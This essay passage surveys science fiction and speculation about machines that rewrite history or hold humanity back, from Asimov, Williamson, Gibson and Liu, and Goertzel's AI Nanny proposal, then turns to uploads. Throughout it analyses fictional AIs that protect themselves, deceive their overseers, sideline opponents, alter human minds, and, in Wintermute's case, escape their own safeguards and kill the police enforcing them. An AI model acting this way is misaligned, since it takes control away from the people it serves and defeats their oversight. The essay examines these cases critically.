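Isaac Asimov's novel *The End of Eternity* (1955) and Stross's novella *Palimpsest* (2009) are about human agencies that edit history. Machines try to change history in the Terminator films, which James Cameron began in 1984, and in the Japanese television series *Vivy: Fluorite Eye's Song* (2021).

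| Story | Who intervenes | What they try to prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The End of Eternity* | A human agency outside ordinary time | Wars and other disasters | Early space travel, and eventually the human species |
| The Terminator films | Skynet, a military AI | The birth of the man who defeats it | Its attack brings about his birth |
| *Vivy* | An AI singer, guided by a program from the future | A war of AIs against people | People she must not save, other AIs and finally herself |
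| *Palimpsest* | The Stasis, a human agency | The permanent extinction of humanity | Its agents' families and original histories |

### An agency and a machine that cause themselves

In Isaac Asimov's *The End of Eternity*, an agency called Eternity recruits people from many centuries and changes history for the general good. Its staff look for the smallest change that will have the effect they want. Andrew Harlan, the main character, once tampered with a mechanism so that a young man missed a lecture. The young man never took up solar engineering, so a war in the following century did not happen.

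Eternity must also protect its own origin. According to its history, Vikkor Mallansohn, an inventor of the twenty-fourth century, created the first time field, but the mathematics he needed dates from the twenty-seventh. Harlan learns that his superiors are about to send a young man named Cooper back with this mathematics, and that Cooper will take Mallansohn's place. Someone did work out the mathematics, but Eternity exists only because it sends Cooper back.

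Harlan believes his superiors have taken away Noÿs, the woman he loves, and in revenge he sends Cooper to the wrong century. He later travels to 1932 with Noÿs to repair the damage, where he learns that she comes from a distant future whose people want Eternity gone. By removing dangers from history, Eternity has also repeatedly removed space travel. When people finally leave Earth for good, they find other species already occupying the galaxy, and humanity loses heart and dies out. Harlan decides not to repair the loop. His time vehicle vanishes, and he and Noÿs remain in 1932.

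Asimov's plot satisfies the first three premises, with an agency, Eternity, in place of the machine. People can overwrite history, Eternity depends on a particular event, and its leaders want it to survive. The plot does not satisfy the fourth, because Eternity can inspect thousands of centuries but does not notice what one of its own employees is planning. A machine without human staff would not have this weakness, but the Eschaton might, because it relies on human agents.

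In *The Terminator*, Skynet tries to change the past. It has started a nuclear war, and by 2029 the human resistance has defeated it. It sends a killer robot to 1984 to murder Sarah Connor before she can give birth to John, the resistance's leader. The resistance sends a soldier, Kyle Reese, to protect her, and Reese becomes John's father. At the end of the film, a boy takes the photograph of Sarah that Reese carried in the future. This fits a single fixed history, in which Skynet's attack cannot succeed and instead leads to John's birth.

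*Terminator 2* (1991) adds a loop like Deutsch's unauthored proof. Engineers at the company Cyberdyne design the processor that leads to Skynet by studying a chip from the robot that Sarah destroyed. In that history, nobody seems to have invented the chip from scratch. Sarah, John and a reprogrammed robot destroy the chip and the research based on it, so the film seems to move from a fixed history to one that people can change.

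In the later sequels, this doesn't prevent a war with machines. In *Terminator 3* (2003), Skynet still launches the war, only later. *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019) ignores that film and removes Skynet from history, but a different military AI, Legion, fights much the same war. As with the national bans that Vinge thought useless, preventing one machine's creation doesn't prevent the singularity if the conditions that produced the machine remain. The producers also had a commercial reason to bring the war back.

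### Travellers who outlive their own history

Early in *Dark Fate*, a robot that Skynet sent back before its defeat finds John Connor and kills him. The robot still exists even though the future in which it was built does not. If time travellers can survive the erasure of the future they came from, the first premise of the argument for a guard is false, at least for machines that have travelled in time.

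In Stross's *Palimpsest*, which won a Hugo Award, a recruit named Pierce has to kill his own grandfather to join the Stasis. The Stasis watches over a history in which humanity repeatedly dies out, and it repopulates Earth each time. The opening, which Worlds Without End reprints, begins "This will never happen" and addresses Pierce as "you" as he follows his grandfather, still a young man, home through the snow. In a passage quoted by ITTDB, a database of time-travel fiction, the recruiters call the killing a measure against nepotism. The killing also leaves Pierce as the only person who remembers his family.

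The killing also protects Pierce, because nobody can erase him by attacking ancestors he has already removed from history. A machine that could step outside history in the same way would survive any change to its origin, so it would not need to watch every navy in the galaxy. But it would lose whatever it valued in the old history, as Pierce loses his parents.

Fantasy Literature's *Palimpsest by Charles Stross* describes the protagonist's twenty years of training, during which somebody tries to kill him in person. Through the attack, he first learns of the Opposition, a group that works against the Stasis. When two organizations can both rewrite history, neither can be sure that a victory will last. Stross had created a similar problem for himself in *Iron Sunrise*, but in *Palimpsest* he makes it part of the setting. The title refers to a parchment that a scribe has scraped clean and written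 on again.

Reviewers disagreed on how well this works. Publishers Weekly found clear thinking about paradox in *Palimpsest* and compared the novella to Anderson's Time Patrol stories. Kara.Reviews admired Stross for not trying to make sense of a world with broken causality, but warned that some readers would find the result too confusing and too brief. Stross has called the novella a rewrite of *The End of Eternity*, and ITTDB's reviewer had hoped he would explain how such an agency reaches the different centuries. He doesn't, though he extends the story to a trillion years and has his characters re-engineer the solar system.

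### An AI that works against its own side

Vivy, the main character of *Vivy: Fluorite Eye's Song*, is meant to make people happy with her singing, unlike the machines in the argument for a guard, which want to survive. She performs at a theme park in 2061. In 2161, as AIs massacre humans, a scientist sends a program named Matsumoto back a hundred years to recruit her. Tappei Nagatsuki and Eiji Umehara wrote the series, and their novels, *Vivy Prototype*, tell an earlier version of the story.

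Matsumoto has a list of turning points in the development of AI, which he calls singularity points. The term has little to do with Vinge's singularity. One of these points is the murder of a politician who wants to give AIs legal rights. In the original history, his death won public sympathy for his bill and helped it become law, so Vivy has to save his life to slow the advance of AI.

Like Asimov's agency, Matsumoto tries to change as little as possible. Soon after the rescue, Vivy learns that an airliner carrying a girl she has befriended is about to crash. Matsumoto physically stops her from helping, because the crash is not on his list. Later she has to destroy Grace, one of her sister AIs, to shut down an artificial island that has gone out of control.

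After a century of this work, the massacre still begins on the original date. The Archive, a system that connects the world's AIs, has concluded that people have stopped developing and now depend on machines for their progress, and that AIs are the true heirs of humanity. Vivy had changed a few dramatic events but not this dependence. The outcome also avoids a paradox, because if she had prevented the massacre decades earlier, the scientist would have had no reason to send Matsumoto.

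The Archive lets Vivy decide humanity's future, and she can shut down every AI by singing a song she composed. She cannot bring herself to sing it the first time, and the scientist sends her back to the start of the massacre to try again. On this second attempt she sings it to the end, and all the AIs shut down, including her.

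## Machines that hold humanity back for its own good

The Eschaton limits what people may do because it wants to survive. Other fictional machines do so because they have orders to look after people and conclude that people are a danger to themselves. "Guardian" is a useful name for a gatekeeper AI that restrains people for their benefit rather than its own.

A guardian may also protect itself, since it can't look after anyone if it is destroyed. The difference would appear if protecting people conflicted with protecting itself. A guardian would let people switch it off if that were best for them, while the Eschaton would never let anyone prevent its birth, however many lives that would save. Few stories include such a conflict, so readers usually have to infer a machine's motive from its instructions.

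The best-known stories about guardian machines are older than Vinge's essays and came from writers worried about war and automation. The machines in these stories prevent a singularity only as part of a much wider control over human life.

### The perfect servants from Wing IV

Astounding Science Fiction published Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" in July 1947. The story takes place in the small town of Two Rivers, where Underhill sells household androids, clumsy machines that respond only to slow, repeated commands. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a building that was not there the week before. Inside are small black humanoids that know his name. They come from a distant planet, Wing IV, and their Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm".

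The humanoids take over the town in a few days by operating as a business, and they give every household a free trial. One of Underhill's salesmen resigns because his new humanoid has told him he no longer needs to work. The bank, impressed by the humanoids' large deposit, refuses Underhill another loan. A humanoid asks him to sign over his company in exchange for its services, and tells him he has no choice because human enterprise is no longer necessary. Upset, he drives through a red light, and a humanoid comes to the car in place of a policeman. It doesn't want to punish him, and explains that driving is too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver.

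The humanoids are all limbs of a single brain on Wing IV, which cannot injure a person except to prevent a greater injury to another. It restrains people because the last part of the directive doesn't let it ignore any risk, however small, or consider what people gain by taking risks. Suppose using a kitchen knife carries a one-in-a-million chance of a serious wound. A parent would weigh this against the value of learning to cook. A machine that considers only the harm has to take the knife away if it can do the cutting itself, and the humanoids can do everything themselves. The duty to obey doesn't make the machine return the knife, because anyone who asks for it back is asking the machine to permit harm.

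The humanoids forbid anything "dangerous, exciting, or new," according to Kirkus Reviews, and scientific research is often all three. People on a planet that the humanoids control could never build a superhuman mind, though nobody in the story mentions the possibility.

Underhill's wife has taken in a lodger named Sledge, a sick old scientist who has been running from the humanoids for nearly fifty years. He turns out to be their inventor. His discoveries in physics had led to a terrible war on Wing IV, and he built the humanoids to keep people from killing one another. He made sure that nobody could change their directive, because he trusted it more than he trusted people. Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands* recounts that he tries to stop them with a new device, but it fails. The humanoids operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful and no longer believes that he invented them. On the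 way home, Underhill assures his humanoid driver that he is perfectly happy too.

### The Machines that would not explain

Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* notes that Williamson's directive covers the same basic points as Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. But Asimov created a much gentler guardian by changing whom the law protects.

Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) ends with "The Evitable Conflict", a story set in 2052. Four Machines, one for each region of Earth, plan the world's economy. War, famine and unemployment have ended. But Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed small errors. A steel company has produced twenty thousand tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, a Spanish mercury mine has fallen behind, and a food plant in China is laying people off. He consults Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour.

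Nobody can check the Machines for faults. Mathematicians spent years designing an artificial brain that could do calculations like their own, then used it to help design a more complicated one. The Machines are the result of ten such steps. Asimov described machines helping to design better machines fifteen years before Good's best-known paper, although in his story people direct the work and the series stops with the Machines. When Byerley asks one of the Machines about the steel, it replies that the matter "admits of no explanation".

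Byerley suspects the Society for Humanity, whose members include powerful industrialists who resent taking orders from a Machine. Several of them had a part in the failures. He thinks they are ignoring the Machines' advice in order to discredit it, and he plans to outlaw the Society. Calvin tells him he has it backwards:

1. The Machines learn from results. If an executive tends to disobey, his Machine allows for this and adjusts its next answer, so that his disobedience produces the outcome it wanted.
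2. Disobedience therefore cannot explain the errors, and the Machines must have intended them.
3. The Machines work for humanity as a whole, so for them the First Law forbids harming humanity or allowing it to come to harm.
4. Economic disruption harms humanity most, and the likeliest cause of disruption is the destruction of the Machines.
5. The Machines must therefore preserve themselves for humanity's sake, and move their enemies out of positions of influence while hurting them as little as possible.

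The engineer in charge of the canal belonged to the Society. He left his post after a cave-in that killed nobody. He protested that he had followed the Machine's figures and that it had later given different ones. Another member lost his iodine plant to a more efficient competitor and took a lesser job there.

Calvin also suggests that the Machine stays silent because people would be unhappy to learn that they no longer decide their own future, and the Machines must not make them unhappy. She says the best future might be a farming society with less culture and fewer people, or a rigid caste system, and that the Machines would take humanity there without telling anyone. So far they have encouraged growth, and the East's yeast industry is twenty times larger than before, but they could hold technology back just as quietly.

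Deseret News (2026), retelling the story, said the Machines were "starting to glitch", which is how it looks to Byerley. Calvin's theory is that nothing has gone wrong. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, because people had always been at the mercy of weather, war and economic forces they did not understand.

### The robots behind a stagnant empire

In *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov made Calvin's extension of the First Law into a separate rule, the Zeroth Law, which puts humanity's safety above any individual's. His robot R. Daneel Olivaw then spends about twenty thousand years applying it in secret. After Asimov's death, three other novelists continued the story in the Second Foundation Trilogy: Gregory Benford's *Foundation's Fear* (1997), Greg Bear's *Foundation and Chaos* (1998) and David Brin's *Foundation's Triumph* (1999). The books follow Hari Seldon,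 the mathematician who foresees the fall of the Galactic Empire.

By the 1990s Asimov's empire needed explaining, because its millions of inhabited worlds had gone twelve thousand years with very little new technology, and Vinge had said that nobody could honestly write about such a future any more. In the trilogy, the robots are largely responsible for this stagnation. Occasionally a planet has a renaissance in which new ideas and inventions arrive faster than its people can absorb them. These planets, called chaos worlds, end in madness and violence. Daneel's robots help the Empire suppress these outbreaks, and they keep people ignorant of their own history and of the robots among them. A childhood illness called brain fever, which is hardest on the brightest children, has a similar effect.

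The robots reason that rapid invention destroys societies and that a robot may not allow humanity to come to harm, so robots must slow invention. Of the three guardians, Daneel comes closest to preventing a singularity on purpose, because he suppresses accelerating change itself.

Other robots reject the Zeroth Law and keep to the original three. They call themselves Calvinians, although Calvin is the first to extend the law to humanity in *I, Robot*. They object, with good reason, that a robot can see when it is about to hurt a person but can only predict harm to humanity. The Zeroth Law therefore permits Daneel to injure people in front of him because of a prediction that may be wrong. Another problem is that the laws protect only humans. In Benford's novel, robots have wiped out alien species to make the galaxy safe for human settlers, since no law required them to protect anyone else.

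### The case for restraint

A good argument for having a guardian needs four premises:

1. The next step in technology or intelligence may be fatal to humanity.
2. People will take it anyway unless something stops them.
3. The guardian judges the danger better than people do.
4. The guardian can lift the restraint later, once the step is safe.

Each story supports some of these and damages others.

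It is hard to learn whether a step is fatal in a world that a guardian already controls. Daneel has seen many renaissances fail, but his robots and the Empire were working against them. To find out whether a renaissance can survive, he would have to leave one alone, and the Zeroth Law forbids this if he thinks the chaos could spread. Williamson's humanoids start from a real danger, since Sledge's physics had already devastated a planet, but they apply the same rule to driving. A society recovers from traffic accidents, so an argument based on the risk of extinction doesn't justify stopping people from driving.

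The claim that people will go ahead regardless has better support. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) argues that humankind should not build strong AI until somebody can show that it is reliably stable and obedient. He doubts that people will wait, because strong AI would give its makers immense power and the logic of an arms race is hard to resist. Byerley tells Calvin that Europe's wars over dynasties and religion seemed inevitable at the time, yet they settled nothing, and the quarrels faded when circumstances changed. He doesn't think people could outlast the next dangerous rivalry in the same way, because with atomic weapons they might not live long enough to see it fade.

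This premise also gives a reason to doubt the guardian's builders, because a guardian is itself a very large step in machine intelligence. If people are too reckless to be trusted with such steps, they are probably too reckless to build a guardian well. Sledge had already given his planet one disastrous invention, and the one he built as a remedy was a disaster that spread to many more planets.

Calvin's theory shows how little anybody could do to check a guardian's judgement, because it explains a rise in production as the Machines doing their job and a fall as something they intended. The official in charge of the Eastern Region admits that waste has grown to nearly a tenth of one per cent of output, about a hundred times the figure in the Machine's first years. He blames the industry's growing complexity, but a Machine that was slowly going wrong would produce the same figures. Calvin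 concedes that her theory is a guess based on a lifetime's work with robots. When Byerley asks how they can take the chance that she is right, she replies that they must.

A machine can also be excellent at recognizing danger but poor at judging what is worth the risk. Underhill's daughter, who was going to be a great musician, gives up her lessons because the humanoids play better than she ever could. Her loss doesn't count as an injury under the directive. If people grow miserable over losses like this, the humanoids treat the misery as the harm and remove it by surgery.

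The promise to lift the restraint holds up worst in these stories. Sledge deliberately made the directive permanent, and Calvin says that nobody can stop the Machines. Daneel looks for a way to end the danger, but he prefers Galaxia, a single mind that would absorb everyone and leave no separate people to set free. Near the end of Brin's novel, Seldon bets him that people will still be publishing the *Encyclopedia Galactica* in a thousand years, which they would hardly need if they all shared a mind. Seldon seems to win the bet, because Asimov's original Foundation stories quote an edition from the year 1020 of the Foundation's calendar.

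Restraint can also make people less able to do without it. In "The Evitable Conflict", the official who runs Europe compares her region to Greece under the Romans, which was safe and peaceful. She calls that a sort of death, but she is quite content. If a guardian withheld dangerous inventions until people like her showed they were ready, it might have to withhold them forever.

### An AI nanny with a fixed term

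The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a designer of the OpenCog system, has proposed a real guardian that would leave on a set date. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he suggested that people build a "mildly superhuman" machine to protect them from their own technology while they work out how to reach a good singularity. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, is a reply to Chalmers, who thought that if no singularity comes in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that people or human-level AIs will have abandoned the effort. A nanny would be one way to abandon it, either permanently or until people understand the subject better.

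In the 2011 article, Goertzel wanted only to delay the singularity, and he wrote as someone who was impatient for it and disliked his own proposal. Most of his premises are also part of the case for restraint. He adds that technology lets smaller and less skilled groups do more and more damage, that a nanny AI would be much easier to build than an AI that could reliably bring about a good singularity, and that a permanent limit on technology would be undesirable.

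The nanny would be connected to surveillance systems around the world, control a huge number of robots, and work to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Goertzel's other conditions seem almost like fixes for the flaws in the fictional guardians, though each leaves something open.

| Condition | Machine that lacks it | Difficulty that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | The humanoids, which never leave | Somebody must have built a safe successor by then |
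| Avoid actions that a strong majority would oppose if they knew in advance | Asimov's Machines, which hide their plans | A majority may accept harm to a minority |
| Stay open to suggestions that it has misread its goals | The humanoids, which treat dissent as an illness | It may misread this condition as well |
| Avoid rapid changes to its own intelligence | Prime Intellect, which expanded in an afternoon | A rival without this limit could overtake it |
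| Prevent technologies that threaten its other goals | None of the guardians | It might ban anything that could switch it off |

Goertzel answered complaints he had heard about the proposal. When asked how the nanny would recognize an invention cleverer than itself, he compared the nanny to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. Somebody asked what would happen if people solved the problem after twenty years and had to wait another 180, and he replied that they would be having a pretty good time meanwhile. He answered only "Oops" to the suggestion that people might notice a fatal flaw shortly after switching the nanny on. He conceded that the project would need either one party to seize power or the world's strongest governments to cooperate far more closely than they did.

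The most damaging published objection is to Goertzel's claim that a nanny is easier to build. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon think a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building an AI that is safe at any level of intelligence. Goertzel had replied to a similar complaint that the hardest problem is keeping an AI's goals stable while it redesigns itself, and that his nanny would hardly redesign itself at all. This removes one problem, but the nanny's designers would still have to choose the right goals. The humanoids' Prime Directive does damage even though it never changes from what Sledge wrote.

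Goertzel wanted his "mildly" superhuman nanny to be about as far above people as people are above apes, and apes have little say in what people do. *First human upload as AI Nanny* accepts that such a machine would be hard to control, and proposes using an uploaded human instead, which would at least resemble the people it watched over. But an upload would also share the human psychology that Goertzel blamed for the corrupting effect of power, and one of his better arguments for a machine was that it need not share it. A surveillance system run by narrower AI would be easier to control than either, but people would then have to decide for themselves what to forbid, so they could no longer justify the system by its better judgement.

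Goertzel also dismissed the worry that the nanny would seek power. Steve Omohundro, another AI researcher, had argued that AI systems with almost any goals would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves. Goertzel thought this applied mainly to AIs competing with others of similar strength. Calvin's reasoning about the Machines suggests otherwise. They have no rivals, but they protect themselves because they couldn't serve humanity if they were destroyed. One of Goertzel's own conditions is that the nanny prevent technologies that would interfere with its work.

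He expected the first advanced AIs to have explicit goals written by their designers, as OpenCog was meant to. He admitted that making a nanny would be harder if the AI imitated the brain and its designers only partly understood how it worked. The leading systems of 2026 are closer to the case he hoped to avoid. They are large neural networks that learn from data, and researchers can explain only some of what happens inside them.

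Goertzel based the nanny's surveillance on *The Transparent Society*, a nonfiction book by David Brin, who also finished the Foundation trilogy. Brin argued that cameras would soon be everywhere and that the public should be able to watch the authorities as well. A nanny that sees everything would meet Brin's standard only if people could also see what it was doing. Daneel's robots hide from the people they protect, so they meet neither Brin's standard nor Goertzel's.

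Whether a nanny would be worth the risk depends partly on how long it has to work. Suppose an attempt at the singularity today would have a 30% chance of killing everyone, and two centuries of research would reduce this to 10%. Suppose also that the nanny has a 0.1% chance each year of going permanently and fatally wrong. It would have about an 82% chance of lasting 200 years, and humanity would then have a 90% chance of surviving the attempt. The overall chance of survival would be about 74%, compared with 70% without a nanny. If the nanny's yearly risk were 0.2%, the overall chance would fall to about 60%. These numbers are invented, but any nanny would need to be extraordinarily reliable for a very long time, and its builders could not test it for two centuries first.

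Goertzel said he found the idea odious, as he did government, and asked critics for a less odious alternative that was still realistic. Several readers tried to suggest one in comments below the article. One expected several human-level AIs to appear at about the same time, some of them warlike, so a nanny might not be the strongest of them. Two others thought of *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a 1970 film in which an American defence computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and takes control of the world to keep the peace.

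### Bans that people enforce

In Frank Herbert's *Dune*, people hold themselves back. For about ten thousand years, since the Butlerian Jihad, a religious commandment has forbidden anyone to make a machine that resembles a human mind. Herbert makes the ban more plausible than Vinge allowed by giving people other ways to do the machines' work. Human computers called Mentats do the calculating, and navigators use a drug to see a safe path between the stars. This differs from guardianship because no superior mind decides what is good for people, and they could in principle change the rule. Herbert treated restraint comically in a different series, with an official Bureau of Sabotage that, according to the SF Encyclopedia, works to keep computerized bureaucracy from speeding up.

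William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) has a police force for the same purpose. The Turing police keep AIs from becoming too intelligent, and every AI has built-in safeguards meant to destroy it if it tries. One AI, Wintermute, wants to merge with another and become something greater than either. It can't remove its own restraints, so it recruits a burnt-out hacker and several others to do it. When Turing agents arrest the hacker, Wintermute kills them with gardening machines. The merger succeeds, and as far as the hacker can tell, the world carries on much as before. The Turing police are trying to confine something that can outthink them, which is the weakness Vinge saw in any attempt at confinement. A guardian AI would have this weakness only if a rival outgrew it.

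### Blockades by an enemy

The sophons in Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem* (2008) hold humanity back so that aliens can conquer it. The Trisolarans, whose own planet is unstable, have sent an invasion fleet that will take more than four centuries to reach Earth. They have noticed how quickly human technology accelerates and fear that people will be far ahead of them by the time the fleet arrives. So they unfold single protons into enormous sheets, build computers on them, fold them up again and send them ahead at nearly the speed of light. On Earth these sophons spy on everyone and falsify the results of particle accelerators, so physicists can learn nothing more about the basic structure of matter. People go on improving the technology they have, and in the sequel they assemble a fleet of two thousand warships, which a single alien probe almost entirely destroys. To a physicist whose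 experiments no longer make sense, a sophon might look much like one of Daneel's robots, although the sophon serves the Trisolarans and the robot serves humanity.

In Dennis E. Taylor's *The Singularity Trap* (2018), alien nanomachines rebuild an asteroid miner's body in metal. Despite its title, the novel is at most a borderline example of this group, because the machines force a change on him rather than keep him within his old limits.

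The Inhibitors in Alastair Reynolds's *Revelation Space* (2000) and its sequels are ancient machines that lie in wait for species that travel between the stars and exterminate the ones they find. *Redemption Ark* (2002) reveals that they intend to steer stars and planets safely through the Milky Way's collision with the Andromeda galaxy, a few billion years from now, so that life can continue. They believe that spacefaring civilizations would get in the way. The Inhibitors are acting for the good of life in general, but the species they destroy won't benefit, so they don't count as guardians of the people they restrain. On a smaller scale, Daneel's Zeroth Law would similarly let him sacrifice one human world to protect the rest.

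## Life after the singularity: uploads, copies and the people left behind

In most post-singularity fiction, people have already copied themselves into computers or rebuilt their bodies, and the story is about how they live afterwards. No machine holds anybody back. When characters are uploads, readers first need to know whether they are the people who were scanned or only programs that remember being them.

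### Whether a copy of a person is that person

The usual argument that a person could survive uploading starts from gradual change. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon operating on a patient who stays awake. The surgeon scans a thin layer of brain, writes a program that behaves the same way, and lets the patient switch back and forth between the two. When the patient can't tell the difference, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next, until the skull is empty. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), an online discussion, one participant objected that even a faithful copy would not keep the original going, and Stross then recommended Moravec's book.

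The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody dies when a surgeon replaces a tiny part of their brain with a device that does the same job.
2. The surgeon can replace the whole brain in steps of this size.
3. The patient therefore survives as a program.
4. It makes no difference how fast the surgeon works.
5. A person would therefore also survive as a copy that somebody made all at once.

One weakness of this argument is that what holds for a single small step may not hold for billions of them. A heap of sand is still a heap after losing one grain, but not after losing nearly all of them. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), Hermann, an upload about nine centuries old, has changed personality so often that Hermann claims to be Hermann's own great-great-grandchild.

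The fourth step has a different weakness, known as the objection from duplication. Moravec's surgery never produces two people, but a scanner might leave the original unharmed. Suppose Ruth walks out of the clinic while her copy wakes up in a computer. If having her memories and character is enough to make somebody Ruth, then both are Ruth, so they must be the same person. But one can have a headache while the other feels fine. Killing the woman who walked out wouldn't solve the problem, because it would be strange if her death could turn the copy into Ruth.

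The philosopher Derek Parfit accepted in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that two people cannot both be Ruth, but he didn't think this mattered much. On his view, she should care whether somebody in the future continues her memories and character, and two people can do that as well as one. If the clinic kills Ruth an hour after her scan, then, she loses little more than that hour, though most people in her place would probably disagree.

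In its entry on Greg Egan, the SF Encyclopedia ranks him with Ted Chiang as perhaps the most rigorous of science fiction's speculative writers. His novel *Permutation City* (1994) takes the case for copying to its limit. Paul Durham, a man in Sydney, experiments on a "Copy" of himself, the novel's word for an upload. He has the Copy count aloud while the computer calculates its mental states in increasingly strange ways, eventually in the wrong order, and the Copy notices nothing.

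In *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers, Egan admits that the wrong-order trial is almost certainly impossible, because nobody could calculate a brain's state ten seconds ahead without calculating the states in between. He also agrees that the experiments prove nothing, since the Copy's final state follows from its starting state however the computer calculates it.

Durham concludes anyway that every possible mind already exists, without a computer. He reasons that if speed, place and order make no difference to the Copy, only the relations between its states matter. Those relations can be found in any large enough collection of events, such as drifting specks of dust, if one picks the right specks in the right order. He sells rich Copies a place in a universe of their own for two million ecus (European currency units) each. He runs the first minute or two of that universe, then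 deletes it, expecting it to continue by itself, and in the novel it does.

The essay *Dust* objects that the rule for picking out the specks would have to contain all the information they seem to hold, so finding it would take as much computing as the theory was meant to save. Others have told Egan that one state of a mind must cause the next. He replies that, according to the theory, causation is just correlation between states. Egan doesn't take the theory very seriously, because the real universe is too orderly. If every arrangement of dust that contained observers were real, far more observers would live amid chaos than under uniform physical laws.

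In *Permutation City*, Thomas is the Copy of a banker and remembers killing a woman when he was young and had a body. If he isn't the same person as the banker, he isn't guilty of the killing, but he also has no claim to the banker's fortune.

In *Diaspora*, Egan at first avoids the duplication problem. Most of humanity has moved into computers through the Introdus, in which tiny machines take the body apart as they record the brain, so no original survives alongside the copy. The problem returns centuries later, when one community of uploads sends a thousand copies of itself to different stars, and the novel moves among several versions of the same characters. These people have stopped worrying about which of them is the real one, though Egan doesn't answer the objection here.

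### Who owns a mind that somebody can copy

Copies in *Permutation City* have no legal rights, because the law counts them as software. The richest protect themselves through trust funds that own their computers. Even they run no faster than a seventeenth of normal speed, so they experience about three weeks for each year outside. Poorer Copies buy computing time on a world market and slow down whenever the price rises. Those who can't afford any stop running until it falls. Some Copies belong to Slow Clubs, where everyone matches the speed of the slowest person present so that friends of different means can still talk.

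Copying would also disrupt democracy. If copies could vote, somebody who doubled her numbers every night would have a majority in a town of a thousand voters after ten nights. Copying would be just as hard on workers. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson argued that employers could copy their best workers freely, and that competition would push wages down towards the cost of running one more copy.

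The Finnish writer Hannu Rajaniemi built three societies around this problem in *The Quantum Thief* (2010) and its sequels, *The Fractal Prince* (2012) and *The Causal Angel* (2014). Uploads in these books are called "gogols", after the Russian novelist Nikolai Gogol, whose *Dead Souls* is about a swindler who buys the legal title to dead serfs. The main character, a thief called Jean le Flambeur, begins the trilogy in a prison where copies of him and other inmates repeatedly face each other with guns in a game meant to teach cooperation.

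The Sobornost, which controls the inner solar system, lets a few founders copy themselves without limit. Each founder has billions of copies, arranged in strict ranks. They own far larger numbers of other people's minds, which they edit and use as parts of machines and weapons, including missiles. They justify this by the Great Common Task, a plan to abolish death that would give these minds eternal life too. Rajaniemi took the name from Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian thinker who held that humanity's duty was to bring back everyone who had ever lived.

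The Oubliette, a walking city on Mars, protects its citizens much better. They still have bodies, and they use time as money. Anyone who runs out dies and serves for a while as one of the Quiet, the machines that keep the city going, before returning to a human body. A system called gevulot lets people decide what others may see, hear and remember about them, down to the contents of a single conversation. This privacy matters because pirates murder people to steal their minds. In an early chapter, a detective investigates one such murder, of a chocolate maker.

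But the arrangement relies on a shared memory that stores everything, and somebody has secretly gained control of it. The city's proud history of revolution turns out to be false. The tyrant who secretly rules the city is another copy of le Flambeur, the thief.

The zoku, descendants of online gaming clans, rely on jewels that hold quantum states. The jewels can't be forged, because quantum mechanics doesn't allow anyone to copy an unknown quantum state exactly. But they also tie each member to the group's wishes, and members can find it hard to tell those wishes from their own.

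Rajaniemi suggests that ownership is only part of the problem. A law could give every upload ownership of its own mind and require its consent before anyone copied it. But if someone else can edit its memories, the upload may sincerely testify that it consented when it didn't. The Oubliette has better laws than the Sobornost but still fails, because its rulers can rewrite every record its citizens have of the past.

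People can also alter their own desires and beliefs. Peer, a poor Copy in *Permutation City*, uses software that gives him a new passion at random, and he spends ages turning table legs in perfect contentment. In *Diaspora*, an upload called Inoshiro sees most of Earth's remaining people die and then installs a set of beliefs that make the physical world seem unimportant. Inoshiro's friend Yatima argues against the change, but Inoshiro now rejects the arguments because of the new beliefs. Inoshiro chose those beliefs freely, but they replaced the self that could have reconsidered the choice.

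### What the changed and the unchanged owe each other

Those deaths come from a burst of radiation that two collapsing stars will send over Earth in four days. Yatima and Inoshiro borrow robot bodies and go to warn the people who still live in flesh, telling them to take shelter or upload. Uploads in *Diaspora* can think roughly eight hundred times faster than people, so four days would be nearly nine years to them. Many of the people they warn suspect a trick to get them into the computers and stay where they are. Yatima and others spend the next few years offering to upload the survivors.

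Egan's posthumans accept a duty to rescue people and a duty not to force anyone. The two conflict here because the surest way to save people would have been to upload them against their will, as Prime Intellect, the AI in Roger Williams's novel, would have done.

In Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998), humans choose war against people who uploaded themselves and went "fast". The uploads took apart Jupiter's moon Ganymede, built a wormhole and then went mad. Allbery (2023), in *The Cassini Division, by Ken MacLeod*, recounts that viruses broadcast from Jupiter shut down nearly every computer on Earth and set off much of the chaos that followed. By the twenty-fourth century, Earth belongs to a prosperous socialist Solar Union, which keeps a military force near Jupiter to destroy anything that rises out of the planet's atmosphere. The Union uses mechanical computers because the uploads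 can infect any electronic one.

Ellen May Ngwethu, a leader of this force, doesn't believe that uploads are people. She wants to finish destroying the minds on Jupiter by bombarding the planet with comets. The minds living there now are sane descendants of the mad ones, and she finds that they may be willing to talk.

Ellen's society has a philosophy called "the true knowledge", which holds that might makes right and that people should cooperate when their interests coincide. When a colleague asks why more powerful beings should be worse than people, Ellen answers, "Because good means good for us!" The colleague replies that anybody with a mind can belong to "us", as long as working together is possible. Shalizi (2015), in *The free development of each is the condition of the war of all against all*, thinks Ellen loses this argument unless she really can destroy the Jovians, in which case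 she no longer needs to fear them or work with them.

Shalizi explains the logic with two bandits. If they rob villages together, each gets $1,000. If they betray each other, both get nothing. If only one betrays the other, the traitor gets $2,000 and the victim loses $500. A bandit who expects just one robbery does best by betraying the other. Suppose instead that after each robbery they meet again with probability w, and that one betrayal ends all cooperation. Loyalty is then worth $1,000/(1 − w) on average and betrayal $2,000, so loyalty is worth more whenever w is above one half.

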